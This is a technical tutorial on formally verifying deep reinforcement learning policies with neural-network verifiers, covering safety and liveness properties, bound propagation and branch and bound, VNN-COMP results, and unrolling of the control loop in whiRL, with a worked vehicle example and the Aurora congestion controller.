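# Verifying deep reinforcement learning policies with neural-network verifiers: safety and liveness

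## Policies, transition systems, and the two kinds of property

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to make a sequence of decisions. At each step the agent receives an observation of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The agent chooses actions using a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A reward that arrives t steps later is usually multiplied by γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. In deep reinforcement learning (DRL) the policy is a neural network.

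Formal verification means proving that a system meets a stated requirement, or finding a concrete case in which it does not. For a DRL policy, verification starts after training, when the network's weights are fixed. It covers what the network will do in every situation that can arise, including those that never came up in training.

Internet congestion control is a good place to see why the question is hard. Every computer that sends data over the Internet has to settle on a sending rate. At too high a rate, packets queue up or disappear; at too low a rate, capacity goes to waste. Aurora, a controller from 2019, leaves the choice to a neural network. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, describe its inputs, which are three statistics about recent traffic:

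- the latency gradient, which shows whether packet delays are rising or falling;
- the latency ratio, which is the current delay divided by the smallest delay so far;
- the sending ratio, which is the number of packets sent divided by the number that arrive.

The network receives these three values for each of the last ten rate decisions, so it has 30 inputs. Its single output raises the sending rate if positive, lowers it if negative, and leaves it unchanged if zero. The network is small, with one hidden layer of 48 neurons, according to *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021).

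Engineers normally test such a controller in a simulator or on a live network. Tests can reveal failures, but they cannot show that there are none. Aurora has thirty inputs, and trying only ten values for each gives 10^30 combinations. At a billion tests per second, running them all would take about thirty trillion years and would still skip everything between the trial values. Eliyahu and colleagues also stress that developers train these controllers on synthetic networks in an emulator but expect them to work on the real Internet. The usual theoretical guarantees about how well a trained model generalises assume that training data and real data come from the same distribution, so they do not apply here.

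Verifying a network one input at a time is a clear improvement on testing, but it ignores how a policy's outputs affect its later inputs. Much of the work on neural-network verification up to 2021 dealt with a single application of the network, and often only with small changes to one fixed input. That suits an image classifier, whose answer about one picture has no effect on the next picture. But suppose that Aurora outputs zero, leaving its sending rate unchanged, while the line is almost idle. This is harmless for one step. The unchanged rate produces new statistics, which enter the next input, and the next output may be positive or zero again. If the output stays zero forever, the sender never takes up the free capacity. One input and one output are not enough to tell whether this will happen. Checking isolated inputs can also raise false alarms, because a network may respond absurdly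 to an input that its earlier actions rule out.

### States, transitions and runs

Model checking, a family of methods from the verification of hardware and software, offers a way to talk about sequences. It describes a system by its possible states and the steps between them, and then looks for forbidden behaviour in that description. Here the system is the closed loop: the policy and the environment together, with each action changing the next observation. Its description is a transition system ⟨S, I, T⟩, which has three parts:

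- S is the set of states. In this line of work a state is an input to the policy, together with the output that the policy computes from it.
- I is the set of initial states, a subset of S.
- T is the transition relation, the set of pairs (x, x′) such that x′ can follow x in one step.

A run is a finite or infinite sequence of states x₁, x₂, x₃, … in which each pair of consecutive states belongs to T. Whether a system meets a requirement depends on the runs that begin in I.

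For Aurora, Eliyahu and colleagues let I contain every state, since a congestion controller should cope with whatever conditions it finds after, say, a change of route. The transition relation follows from the input being a sliding window over the past. With a window of three entries instead of ten, (a, b, c) can only lead to (b, c, e), where e is the newest measurement. The policy is deterministic, but the same sending rate can lead to many different values of e, depending on other traffic. So one state of Aurora can have infinitely many successors.

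A much smaller system makes it possible to do the arithmetic by hand. A vehicle approaches a target, and the state is its distance d from the target, a number in the interval [0, 10]. Any distance in the interval may be the initial one. The policy is a network with a single neuron, which outputs a speed

u = 0.5 · ReLU(d − 1).

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, x): it leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into zero. It is the most common building block of the networks that verifiers can handle. After one step at speed u the new distance is d′ = d − u. For d above 1 this works out as

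d′ = d − 0.5(d − 1) = (d + 1)/2,

and for d at or below 1 the speed is zero and the vehicle stays where it is. Each state has exactly one successor, so the transition relation is a function. From d = 10 the run begins as follows.

| Step | Distance d | Speed u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 2.125 | 0.5625 |
| 4 | 1.5625 | 0.28125 |

This run starts at a distance of 10, and the part of the distance above 1 halves at every step, so after n steps the distance is 1 + 9/2ⁿ. The goal is to come within a distance of 2, which the run does at step 4.

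### Safety and liveness

Requirements on runs come in two basic kinds, safety and liveness. The distinction goes back to Lamport (1977). *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* deals with programs that run several processes at once. Their steps can interleave in so many ways that exhaustive testing is impossible, as it is for a policy in an unpredictable environment. Lamport defined a safety property as one which states that something will not happen, and a liveness property as one which states that something must happen. In his examples, safety means that a program never stops with a wrong answer, and liveness means that it eventually stops. A program that runs forever without producing anything satisfies this safety property, which is why safety is rarely enough on its own.

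Amir and colleagues give one requirement of each kind for Aurora, both for excellent network conditions, with no packet loss and delays close to the minimum. The safety requirement is that Aurora never lowers its sending rate in the next step under such conditions. The liveness requirement is that Aurora eventually raises the rate if such conditions persist.

Checking these sentences requires a numerical definition of "excellent". Eliyahu and colleagues define conditions as excellent when all ten latency gradients lie between −0.01 and 0.01, all ten latency ratios lie between 1.00 and 1.01, and all ten sending ratios equal 1. They concede that these constants are fairly ad hoc. A bad state for the safety requirement is then one with excellent conditions and a negative output.

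Neither requirement implies the other. If conditions stay excellent and Aurora's outputs begin −0.2, 0.3, it violates the safety requirement at the first step but meets the liveness requirement at the second. If it outputs 0 forever under the same conditions, it meets the safety requirement but violates the liveness requirement.

The informal definitions leave some room for argument about what counts as a "something". Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, removed it. They treat a property as a set R of endless sequences of states, the acceptable ones, and a system has the property if all its runs belong to R. (A run that stops becomes endless by repeating its last state.) Write α for a finite sequence of states, β for an endless one, and αβ for the first followed by the second. The definitions are then:

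- R is a safety property if every endless sequence outside R has a finite beginning α such that αβ lies outside R for every β.
- R is a liveness property if for every finite sequence α there is some β such that αβ lies in R.

Under the first definition, a violation of safety happens at an identifiable moment, and nothing afterwards can repair it. The finite beginning α is a bad prefix. For the vehicle, "the speed never exceeds 4" is a safety property. The run from 10 violates it because its first speed is 4.5, so the one-state sequence consisting of 10 is a bad prefix.

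The second definition says that every finite sequence of states can be continued in a way that satisfies the property. "The distance eventually falls to 2 or below" is a liveness property because any finite list of distances could continue with a 1. The continuation β can be any sequence of states, including one the system could never produce, so whether a requirement counts as liveness depends only on the requirement. A proof is still needed to show that the policy actually produces a continuation that satisfies it.

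A recording of a finite run can be enough to refute a safety property, but it cannot by itself refute a liveness property, because the good event might have happened one step after the recording stopped. A counterexample to liveness has to describe an infinite run, for instance by giving a finite run that returns to an earlier state and can repeat the same loop forever.

Many practical requirements combine safety and liveness, such as "the vehicle reaches a distance of 2, and until then its speed stays at or below 5". Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property R, let C be the smallest safety property that contains R, and let L contain every endless sequence except those that are in C but not in R. The sequences in both C and L are then exactly those in R.

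It remains to show that L is a liveness property. If it were not, some finite sequence α would have no continuation in L, so every continuation of α would lie in C and outside R. Removing these continuations from C would leave a smaller safety property that still contains R, but C was defined as the smallest. A designer with a mixed requirement can therefore always split it and prove the two halves separately, which is convenient because they call for different kinds of argument. A proof of safety shows that some condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it, while a proof of liveness needs a quantity that cannot decrease forever.

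### The verification query

A neural-network verifier takes a network N, a condition P on the network's input and a condition Q on its output, and determines whether there is an input x such that P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold. This problem is called a verification query. The conditions are usually linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not", because most verifiers accept little else. The verifier has no built-in representation of runs or environments.

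By convention, Q describes a violation of the designer's requirement. SAT ("satisfiable") means that a violating input exists, and the verifier returns one. UNSAT means that no such input exists, so the requirement holds for every input that satisfies P. UNSAT is therefore the desired result, though newcomers tend to read the two answers the wrong way round.

The vehicle's policy illustrates both answers. Let P be 0 ≤ d ≤ 10. If the speed must never exceed 5, Q is u > 5. The largest speed the network can produce is 0.5 · (10 − 1) = 4.5, so the answer is UNSAT, and this single answer covers the infinitely many distances between 0 and 10. If the limit is 4 instead, Q becomes u > 4, and the answer is SAT with, for example, d = 10.

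One query can also check Aurora's safety requirement. P requires the 30 inputs to describe excellent conditions, and Q requires the output to be negative. Since every state of Aurora is a possible initial state, any input the verifier returns is a complete violating run of length one, and UNSAT would prove the requirement for all runs.

The liveness requirement cannot be expressed as a query about a single application of the network. A verifier can check whether some input with excellent conditions gives an output of zero or less, but SAT would only show that Aurora may fail to raise its rate once, which the requirement permits. The vehicle has the same problem. One step from distance 10 leads to 5.5, which is still above 2, but the run reaches the goal three steps later. Checking liveness involves several applications of the network, linked by the transition relation, and whoever writes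 the query has to encode those links.

### Origin of the approach

The tools for this appeared between 2017 and 2021. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver for linear arithmetic with ReLU constraints and applied it to the networks of ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. These networks were ten times larger than those earlier methods could analyse. In *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (2019), Kazak, Barrett and colleagues presented Verily, to their knowledge the first framework for formally verifying deep reinforcement learning, though its evaluation covered only the shortest possible paths and cycles. In 2021, Eliyahu and colleagues presented whiRL, which searched for violations along longer runs, up to a fixed number of steps, in Aurora and two other networked systems. Later that year, Amir and colleagues released whiRL 2.0, which added methods for proving that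 a property holds on runs of any length.

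## How a neural-network verifier answers one question

The vehicle moves by u in each step, so it overshoots its target if u is larger than the remaining distance d. Whether it can ever overshoot is a verification query in which P is 0 ≤ d ≤ 10 and Q is u > d. School algebra is enough to answer this for a single neuron, but a verifier needs a procedure that also works for hundreds. Most current tools use some version of the same procedure. They compute bounds for every neuron, replace the bent ReLU function with straight lines where necessary, and split the problem into cases when the result is too imprecise.

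Q compares the output with an input, but many tools accept only conditions on the output. The usual solution is to pass the input through to the output layer and have the network compute the difference. Here that difference is the margin m = d − u, and a negative margin is a violation.

### Bounding each neuron

The fastest way to compute bounds is interval arithmetic, which passes a range of values through the network one operation at a time. The vehicle's neuron has input z and output r. Since d lies in [0, 10], z = d − 1 lies in [−1, 9], r = ReLU(z) lies in [0, 9], and u = 0.5r lies in [0, 4.5]. These bounds are enough to show that the earlier query about speeds above 5 is UNSAT.

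The intervals do not settle whether overshooting is possible. The smallest margin they allow is 0 − 4.5 = −4.5, which would be a violation. But this pairs a distance of 0 with a speed of 4.5, which the policy produces only at a distance of 10. Both intervals are correct, but interval arithmetic does not keep track of how speed depends on distance.

The verifier also uses the bounds to sort the neurons. If z can never be negative, the neuron is always active and r = z. If z can never be positive, the neuron is always inactive and r = 0. In both cases the neuron is stable, and the verifier can treat it as a linear function. A neuron is unstable if its range includes both negative and positive values, as the vehicle's neuron does with its range of −1 to 9.

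### Relaxing the unstable neurons

For an unstable neuron with z between ℓ and h, the graph of ReLU is flat up to zero and then rises. A straight line from its left end to its right end lies on or above the graph everywhere, and a line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies on or below it:

αz ≤ r ≤ h(z − ℓ)/(h − ℓ), for any α between 0 and 1.

This is the linear relaxation of the neuron. With ℓ = −1 and h = 9, the upper line is r ≤ 0.9(z + 1). Since z + 1 = d, this gives r ≤ 0.9d and therefore u ≤ 0.45d. The margin is then at least d − 0.45d = 0.55d, which is never negative on [0, 10], so the verifier returns UNSAT without splitting anything.

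The relaxed network is an over-approximation of the policy. It allows every combination of distance and speed that the policy can produce, and some that it cannot, such as a speed of 0.45 at a distance of 1, where the policy's speed is 0. So if the relaxed network allows no violation, the policy cannot produce one.

In a network with many layers, the verifier works backwards from the output. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe this method for their tool, α,β-CROWN, in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. To find a lower bound on the margin, the tool writes the margin as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. It replaces each neuron with its lower line if its weight is positive and its upper line if its weight is negative. This gives an expression in the neurons of the previous layer, and the tool repeats the step until only the network's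 inputs remain. It can then easily minimize this linear expression over the input box by setting each input to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and its upper limit if its coefficient is negative.

The bound used the neuron's upper line because the neuron has a negative weight in the vehicle's margin, d − 0.5r. The relaxation also requires the range of every neuron's input, which the tool finds by applying the same procedure to each earlier neuron. One backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient during training. The slopes α can be chosen freely, so α,β-CROWN adjusts them by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound.

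### Splitting into cases

The relaxation is sometimes too loose to answer a question. Suppose the designer wants to know whether the vehicle can move faster than 1 when it is within 2.5 of the target. Q is now "u > 1 and d ≤ 2.5", and P still covers the whole interval [0, 10]. The true answer is no, because the speed at a distance of 2.5 is only 0.75. But the relaxation permits any speed up to 0.45 · 2.5 = 1.125 there, so a linear solver may return d = 2.5 and u = 1.1 as a violation. Running the policy on d = 2.5 gives u = 0.75, which does not violate the property. The query is still unanswered, because the solver has found only a spurious counterexample, a violation that exists only in the over-approximation.

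The verifier then splits the unstable neuron into its two cases:

- If the neuron is active, then u = 0.5(d − 1), which is at most 0.75 for distances up to 2.5.
- If the neuron is inactive, then u = 0.

Neither case allows a speed above 1, so the answer is UNSAT. The neuron is linear within each case, so neither case needs approximation.

The verifier can also split the range of inputs. No distance in [5, 10] satisfies d ≤ 2.5, so that half contains no violation. On [0, 5] the neuron's input lies between −1 and 4, which lowers the upper line to u ≤ 0.4d. At distances up to 2.5 the speed is therefore at most 1, so this half contains no violation either. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them, as in many control problems. Splitting neurons is usually better for a network with thousands of inputs, such as an image classifier.

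The cycle of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound. The verifier discards every case whose bounds exclude a violation and splits the others again. It stops with UNSAT when no cases are left, or with SAT when it finds an input on which the actual network violates the requirement. For the query "can the speed exceed 4?", the active case leaves the linear conditions 0.5(d − 1) > 4 and d ≤ 10. A linear solver might return d = 9.5, where the network's actual output is a speed of 4.25, so the verifier returns SAT. In practice the tool also has a time limit and returns "unknown" if it reaches it.

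### Why unstable neurons drive the cost

With n unstable neurons, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states. Once a combination is fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. Splitting every unstable neuron therefore always gives an answer, but it may require solving an enormous number of cases. If all 48 hidden neurons of Aurora were unstable, there could be 2⁴⁸ cases, or about 280 trillion, which would take roughly nine years at a million cases per second. If the bounds showed 38 of the neurons to be stable, at most 1,024 cases would remain.

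Verifiers put much effort into computing tight bounds because tighter bounds make more neurons stable before the search begins and let the tool discard a case after fixing only a few neurons. Fixing one neuron also narrows the ranges of others, so most real queries need far fewer than 2ⁿ cases.

The Reluplex paper proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth on every query. NP-complete means that a correct SAT answer is easy to check and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem whose "yes" answers are easy to check. Here, given the right combination of active and inactive neurons, one linear program confirms that a violation exists. The standard way to prove hardness is to turn a known hard problem into a verification query. One such problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every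 clause in a list, where each clause has three variables or negated variables.

The translation takes a few neurons per clause. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 0 means false and 1 means true. For the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", a neuron computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. To rule out fractional values, two more neurons per variable compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The query "can all these quantities be zero at once?" has the answer SAT exactly when the clauses have a solution. A verifier that was fast on every query would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known algorithm does.

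The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, includes 100 queries of this type. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that four tools solved all of them, with formulas of up to 100 variables. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many individual queries are manageable. Two other tools, NNV and n2v, found all 50 satisfying inputs but proved none of the 50 UNSAT cases, which require a proof covering every input rather than a single violating one.

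Another set in the competition, Relusplitter, isolates the effect of instability. It contains networks that have been rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. The correct answer for a given property stays the same, but the query becomes harder. How hard a network is to verify therefore depends on how it represents its function as well as on the function itself.

### SMT solvers and bound propagation

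Reluplex and its successor Marabou are satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine logical case analysis with a specialised procedure, here one for linear arithmetic. Reluplex treats a neuron's input z and output r as separate variables. A linear solver first looks for values that satisfy all the linear constraints, ignoring the link r = max(0, z). When the values break that link for some neuron, Reluplex adjusts one of the two values to restore it and lets the linear solver restore the other constraints. It splits the neuron into two cases only if repeated adjustments fail. The method is exact, and its SAT answers come with concrete inputs, but much of its work is sequential.

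α,β-CROWN reverses the priorities by using cheap, approximate bounds on a very large number of cases. It begins with an attack, a gradient-based search for a violating input, because a violation found this way saves the rest of the work. If the attack fails, the tool computes bounds once without splitting. Only if these are inconclusive does it start branch and bound, and it can then process tens of thousands of subdomains at the same time on a graphics processor (GPU).

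Li and colleagues argue that two exact methods, SMT solving and mixed-integer programming, scale poorly because they make little use of GPUs. Their own tool competes with these methods, but Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) reached a similar view in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. In their comparison on policy networks, bound propagation consistently outperformed exact solvers as the number of queries grew. They still recommend SAT-based solvers, among which they include Marabou, for debugging, where the aim is to find a concrete failure.

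The division is also less sharp than it used to be. NeuralSAT organises its search like an SMT solver. When a combination of neuron states leads to a contradiction, it records the combination and avoids it in the rest of the search. But it uses approximate bounds for the arithmetic, as α,β-CROWN does.

### What one answer says about a policy

For a policy, a query of this kind checks whether any observation in a given region leads to an unsafe action. Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification. Their example is a robot that receives distance readings from a laser scanner and chooses whether to go forward, left or right. The policy computes a score for each action and takes the action with the highest score. When an obstacle is straight ahead, the robot should not go forward, even if the readings are slightly wrong. P is then a small box around those readings, and Q is the condition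 that the score for "forward" is at least as high as the other two. UNSAT means that no readings in the box make the robot go forward.

A tool that works with bounds proves this by computing a set that contains every possible output and showing that it does not overlap the unsafe set. If the two sets overlap, the result is inconclusive until the tool refines its bounds or finds a real violation. Marzari and colleagues' formal definition instead counts a property as violated only if the whole output set is unsafe. This definition misses most violations, such as the vehicle breaking a speed limit of 4 when its speeds fill the interval [0, 4.5].

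The query about overshooting is unusually broad. P covers every distance the vehicle can have, so the UNSAT answer holds at every step of every run. The robot's box covers only one situation, so the answer does not show whether the robot will get into trouble from a neighbouring one. A SAT answer may be a false alarm if no run reaches the observation the tool returns.

A query about the policy alone doesn't account for how the environment responds, even if its input region covers every observation. Suppose a current pushes the vehicle back by 1 in each step, so d′ = d − u + 1. This changes neither the policy nor the answer to any query about the speed it chooses at a given distance. But for distances above 1, the next distance is now 0.5d + 1.5, and the run from 10 continues with 6.5, 4.75 and 3.875. The distance approaches 3, so the vehicle never gets within 2 of the target.

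VNN-LIB, the standard file format for verification queries, originally could not express a property that involves several applications of one network. According to Ladner and colleagues, version 2.0 added support for such properties in 2026.

### Performance on policy networks

Marzari and colleagues compared tools on fully connected ReLU policies for four tasks. The tasks were ACAS Xu, the aircraft system on which Reluplex was first tried; CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole; LunarLander, in which a spacecraft has to land; and Dubins rejoin, in which an aircraft joins another in formation. Each query asked whether sensor noise could change the action that the policy selects in a single decision. Many tools took similar amounts of time on ACAS Xu, but their times differed more on the other tasks. α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl, which also relies on bound propagation, scaled best.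 The survey does not compare tools on properties of whole runs, because there are no standard benchmarks for them.

Several of VNN-COMP's sets come from control, but none is for CartPole, LunarLander or Dubins rejoin. The table shows how many queries each of five 2026 entrants solved within the time limit. A dash means the results don't list the tool for that set.

| Set | Queries | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | SuperSimple |
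|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 183 | 92 |
| Aircraft taxiing (LinearizeNN) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 15 |
| Safety certificates (cersyve) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 6 |
| Quadrotor stability (LSNC-ReLU) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | – | – |
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 50 | 49 | 49 | – | – |
| Computer systems (NN4Sys) | 194 | 194 | 184 | 163 | 121 | 26 |

The ACAS Xu row is a good measure of progress. When researchers first ran these queries, some took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per query. The networks are small, with 300 neurons and five inputs each.

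SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, runs an attack and then computes bounds without splitting. It proved only 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold. In the cersyve set, it proved none of the six properties that hold, although it found all six violations. Comparing its results with those of the other tools gives a rough idea of how much branch and bound contributes.

The tools' results differed most on the quadrotor set, which tests whether a controller's stability certificate is valid. Two tools solved it completely, while PyRAT found eight violations and proved nothing. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this set and NN4Sys, so the tool's perfect scores on them are weaker evidence than those on ACAS Xu. On the 50 cruise-control queries, α,β-CROWN claimed 34 proofs and two other tools claimed 17 violations. That makes 51 answers, so at least one proof must conflict with a claimed violation,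 which the competition's rules on numerical tolerance allow for.

α,β-CROWN won overall in 2026, as it had in 2025, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, placed NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. Second place in 2026 went to the newcomer Vibecheck, which its two developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It had no incorrect results in the regular track. Marabou took part in neither year, so the rankings do not show how the leading tools compare with it today.

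Verifiers' good results on control do not extend to networks of every size. In 2026, one set consisted of image classifiers trained to be easier to verify, and the winner solved 38 of its 60 queries. Policies with a few carefully chosen inputs are far easier to verify than policies that take camera images.

### Finding all unsafe inputs

A SAT answer gives one bad input, but a designer who wants to repair a policy would rather know all of them. For the vehicle with a speed limit of 4, the bad inputs are all distances above 9. The designer can then collect more training data at those distances or have a backup controller take over there.

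To compute the unsafe set exactly, a verifier must follow every branch to the end instead of stopping at the first violation. The result is a collection of polytopes (regions with flat sides), one for each combination of neuron states that contains unsafe inputs. This problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a problem like 3-SAT. Approximate methods describe only part of the set or accept a small error. Marzari and colleagues give the following figures. Coverage is the share of the unsafe set that a method found, and VCAS is another aircraft collision-avoidance task.

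| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352.21 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| CartPole | PREMAP | 75.5% | 0% | 32.37 s |
| CartPole | ε-ProVe | 76.47% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| CartPole | RF-ProVe | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| LunarLander | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 85.42 s |
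| LunarLander | ε-ProVe | 76.51% | 0.5% | 12.2 s |
| LunarLander | RF-ProVe | 75.63% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656.47 s |
| Dubins rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260.23 s |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

On VCAS, the exact method took 1 hour 45 minutes, about 500 times as long as PREMAP. The comparison includes no exact result for the other three tasks. ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe are even faster than PREMAP because they rely on sampling, which also means their guarantees hold only with a stated probability. The figures come from earlier work by Marzari, who helped develop ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe.

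For safety, the coverage column matters more than the error column. On CartPole and LunarLander, all three methods missed roughly a quarter of the unsafe inputs. A backup controller that takes over only in the regions they found would leave that quarter unguarded. The alternative is a method that computes an outer bound, a region certain to contain every unsafe input. The backup controller would then also intervene in some harmless situations, and according to Marzari and colleagues, such methods still scale poorly to large policies.

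## Unrolling the control loop into one larger network

The tool whiRL, by Eliyahu and colleagues, checks several consecutive decisions without changing the verifier, using a construction usually called unrolling. It places k copies of the policy side by side as one larger network and adds constraints that make each copy's input a possible successor of the previous copy's input. A single query about the larger network then covers k decisions.

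### Building the query

The formula behind the construction comes from bounded model checking, an established method that searches for violations only among runs of limited length. With I and T from the transition system, now written as conditions, and B(x) for "x is a bad state", a safety violation within k states exists exactly when this formula is true:

∃ x₁, …, xₖ : I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ))

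In words, some run starts in an initial state, moves only by permitted transitions and contains at least one bad state. whiRL turns the formula into the three parts of a verification query:

- The network N consists of k copies of the policy. For a policy with 30 inputs and one output, N has 30k inputs and k outputs.
- P requires the first block of inputs to be an initial state and each later block to follow from the previous one according to T. The next state depends on the action, so P has to mention the outputs of the copies as well as their inputs. Marabou, the verifier that whiRL uses, allows this.
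- Q requires at least one of the k states to be bad.

Marabou needs no modification, because the unrolled problem is an ordinary query about a rather wide network. If the result is SAT, the values Marabou returns for the k blocks of inputs form the violating run, in order. If the result is UNSAT, no run of up to k states violates the property.

Suppose the vehicle starts at a distance between 5 and 10, and the designer wants it to be closer than 4 after one step. One copy of the policy is enough to check this. P is 5 ≤ d₀ ≤ 10, and Q is d₀ − u₀ ≥ 4, where u₀ is the speed the policy chooses at d₀. The distance after one step is (d₀ + 1)/2, which is at least 4 whenever d₀ is at least 7, so the answer is SAT. The verifier might return d₀ = 7, where the speed is 3 and the next distance is exactly 4.

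If the designer allows two steps instead, the query has two copies of the policy, with inputs d₀ and d₁ and outputs u₀ and u₁:

- P: 5 ≤ d₀ ≤ 10 and d₁ = d₀ − u₀
- Q: d₁ − u₁ ≥ 4

The distance after two steps is (d₀ + 3)/4. It would be 4 or more only if the vehicle started at 13 or more, so the answer is UNSAT. Without the equation for d₁ in P, the verifier could set d₁ = 10 regardless of the first action and wrongly report a violation. Q constrains only the last copy here because the requirement concerns only that step. For a requirement on every step, Q joins one condition per copy with "or", as in the general formula.

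How much unrolling a safety property needs depends on the initial states. One of Aurora's safety requirements is that the controller lower its sending rate when delays stay close to the minimum but at least half of the packets are lost. Using a single copy of the network, whiRL found a violation in which losses are high and fluctuating but the network outputs 0, which keeps the rate unchanged. Checking longer runs would not uncover any other violating states, because every state of Aurora is a possible initial state. In contrast, runs of Pensieve, a policy that picks the resolution for each few-second chunk of a streamed video, begin when the player has downloaded only the first chunk, at a default resolution, and all older entries in its history are zero. One copy covers only the first decision after that, and reaching the eighth decision takes eight copies.

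### Describing the environment

P also has to state how the environment responds to each action, using only the linear conditions that most verifiers accept. The vehicle's environment is a single equation, d′ = d − u. Eliyahu and colleagues give a small example of a conditional response, in which a positive output y makes the environment raise each input x by up to ½ and any other output makes it lower x by up to ½:

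- if y > 0, then x ≤ x′ ≤ x + ½;
- if y ≤ 0, then x − ½ ≤ x′ ≤ x.

This relation is piecewise linear because each case contains only linear inequalities. It also allows infinitely many successors for each state, and the verifier searches through all of them.

Many real environments are too complicated to describe exactly, so whiRL's developers deliberately make the transition relation too permissive. It must include every transition that can really happen, but it may also include some that cannot. This over-approximates the environment rather than the network, so an UNSAT answer is still a valid proof, but a SAT answer may be a spurious counterexample.

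Both effects show up if a current pushes the vehicle back in each step and the designer knows only that the push is between 0 and 1. The equation for the next distance becomes

d − u ≤ d′ ≤ d − u + 1.

With the strongest push, a vehicle that starts at 10 moves to 6.5 and then to 4.75. The query "at least 4 after two steps" is now SAT. But if the real current never pushes by more than 0.25, the largest distance after two steps is 3.625, and the violation is spurious. The query "at least 5 after two steps" is UNSAT even with the exaggerated current, so it is also UNSAT with the real one. A designer who receives a counterexample has to check whether the environment could produce it and, if not, tighten T and run the query again.

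When a policy observes a sliding window of recent measurements, consecutive inputs overlap, and this overlap determines much of the transition relation. Only three of the 30 values in Aurora's next input are new, one for each statistic. Over ten inputs, the verifier therefore has 57 values to choose (30 for the first input and three for each of the nine that follow), compared with 300 if the inputs were unrelated. However, whiRL's description of Aurora does not model the link or competing traffic, so it may allow sequences of measurements that no real network would produce.

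Pensieve's inputs include similar histories, along with the number of remaining chunks, which falls by one at each step, and the last resolution, which must match the policy's previous choice. They also include the download time and throughput of each past chunk. The product of these two values is the chunk's size, which makes the relationship between them nonlinear. The whiRL team could not express this constraint, so they used only queries that fixed one of the two values.

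The policy must also be piecewise linear. Aurora's original network used the hyperbolic tangent, which is a smooth curve, but whiRL needs ReLU. Eliyahu and colleagues replaced the function and retrained the network, which earned rewards similar to the original's. Their Aurora results therefore apply to the retrained network, not the one Aurora's developers published.

Newer verifiers have relaxed this restriction. Li and colleagues write the closed loop as one function, g(x) = f(x, π(x)), where π is the policy and f gives the next state. α,β-CROWN can compute bounds on g directly, even if f is nonlinear or a neural network. This makes the environment part of the computation instead of a set of constraints in P, and applying g repeatedly covers further steps.

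### The cost of each extra copy

Chaining k copies of a policy with n neurons raises the worst case from 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons to 2ᵏⁿ. For Aurora's 48 neurons, two copies allow about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations and ten copies about 3 × 10¹⁴⁴.

Unrolling also tends to make more neurons look unstable. When the vehicle starts between 5 and 10, its neuron is active in both copies, and the true distance after one step lies between 3 and 5.5. Interval arithmetic subtracts a speed between 2 and 4.5 from a distance between 5 and 10 and gives a range of 0.5 to 8. The second neuron's input then appears to lie between −0.5 and 7, so the verifier has to treat that neuron as unstable. Because each copy adds to the imprecision from the previous one, the computed range after two steps is −3 to 8, although the true range is 2 to 3.25.

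Eliyahu and colleagues measured running times on a single processor thread. Their hardest queries for Aurora, which use the same chain of copies, checked the liveness requirement that the controller eventually lowers its rate if heavy losses persist. These queries took seconds for k up to 3, minutes for k from 4 to 6, and hours for k = 7 and 8. At k = 9, where the network has only 432 neurons, whiRL had not produced an answer after 24 hours. Pensieve's queries took a few seconds at k = 2 and roughly an hour at k = 8. Depth isn't the only factor, since queries for another Aurora liveness requirement took only seconds even at k = 10.

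This growth is why the whiRL team chose controllers for computer systems. They estimated that verifiers in 2021 could handle at most tens of thousands of neurons, and every extra step adds neurons that count toward that limit. They collected the sizes of published policies in this field, shown here in order.

| System | Task | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRM | Resource allocation | 20 |
| Unnamed | Resource and power management | 30 |
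| Aurora | Congestion control | 48 |
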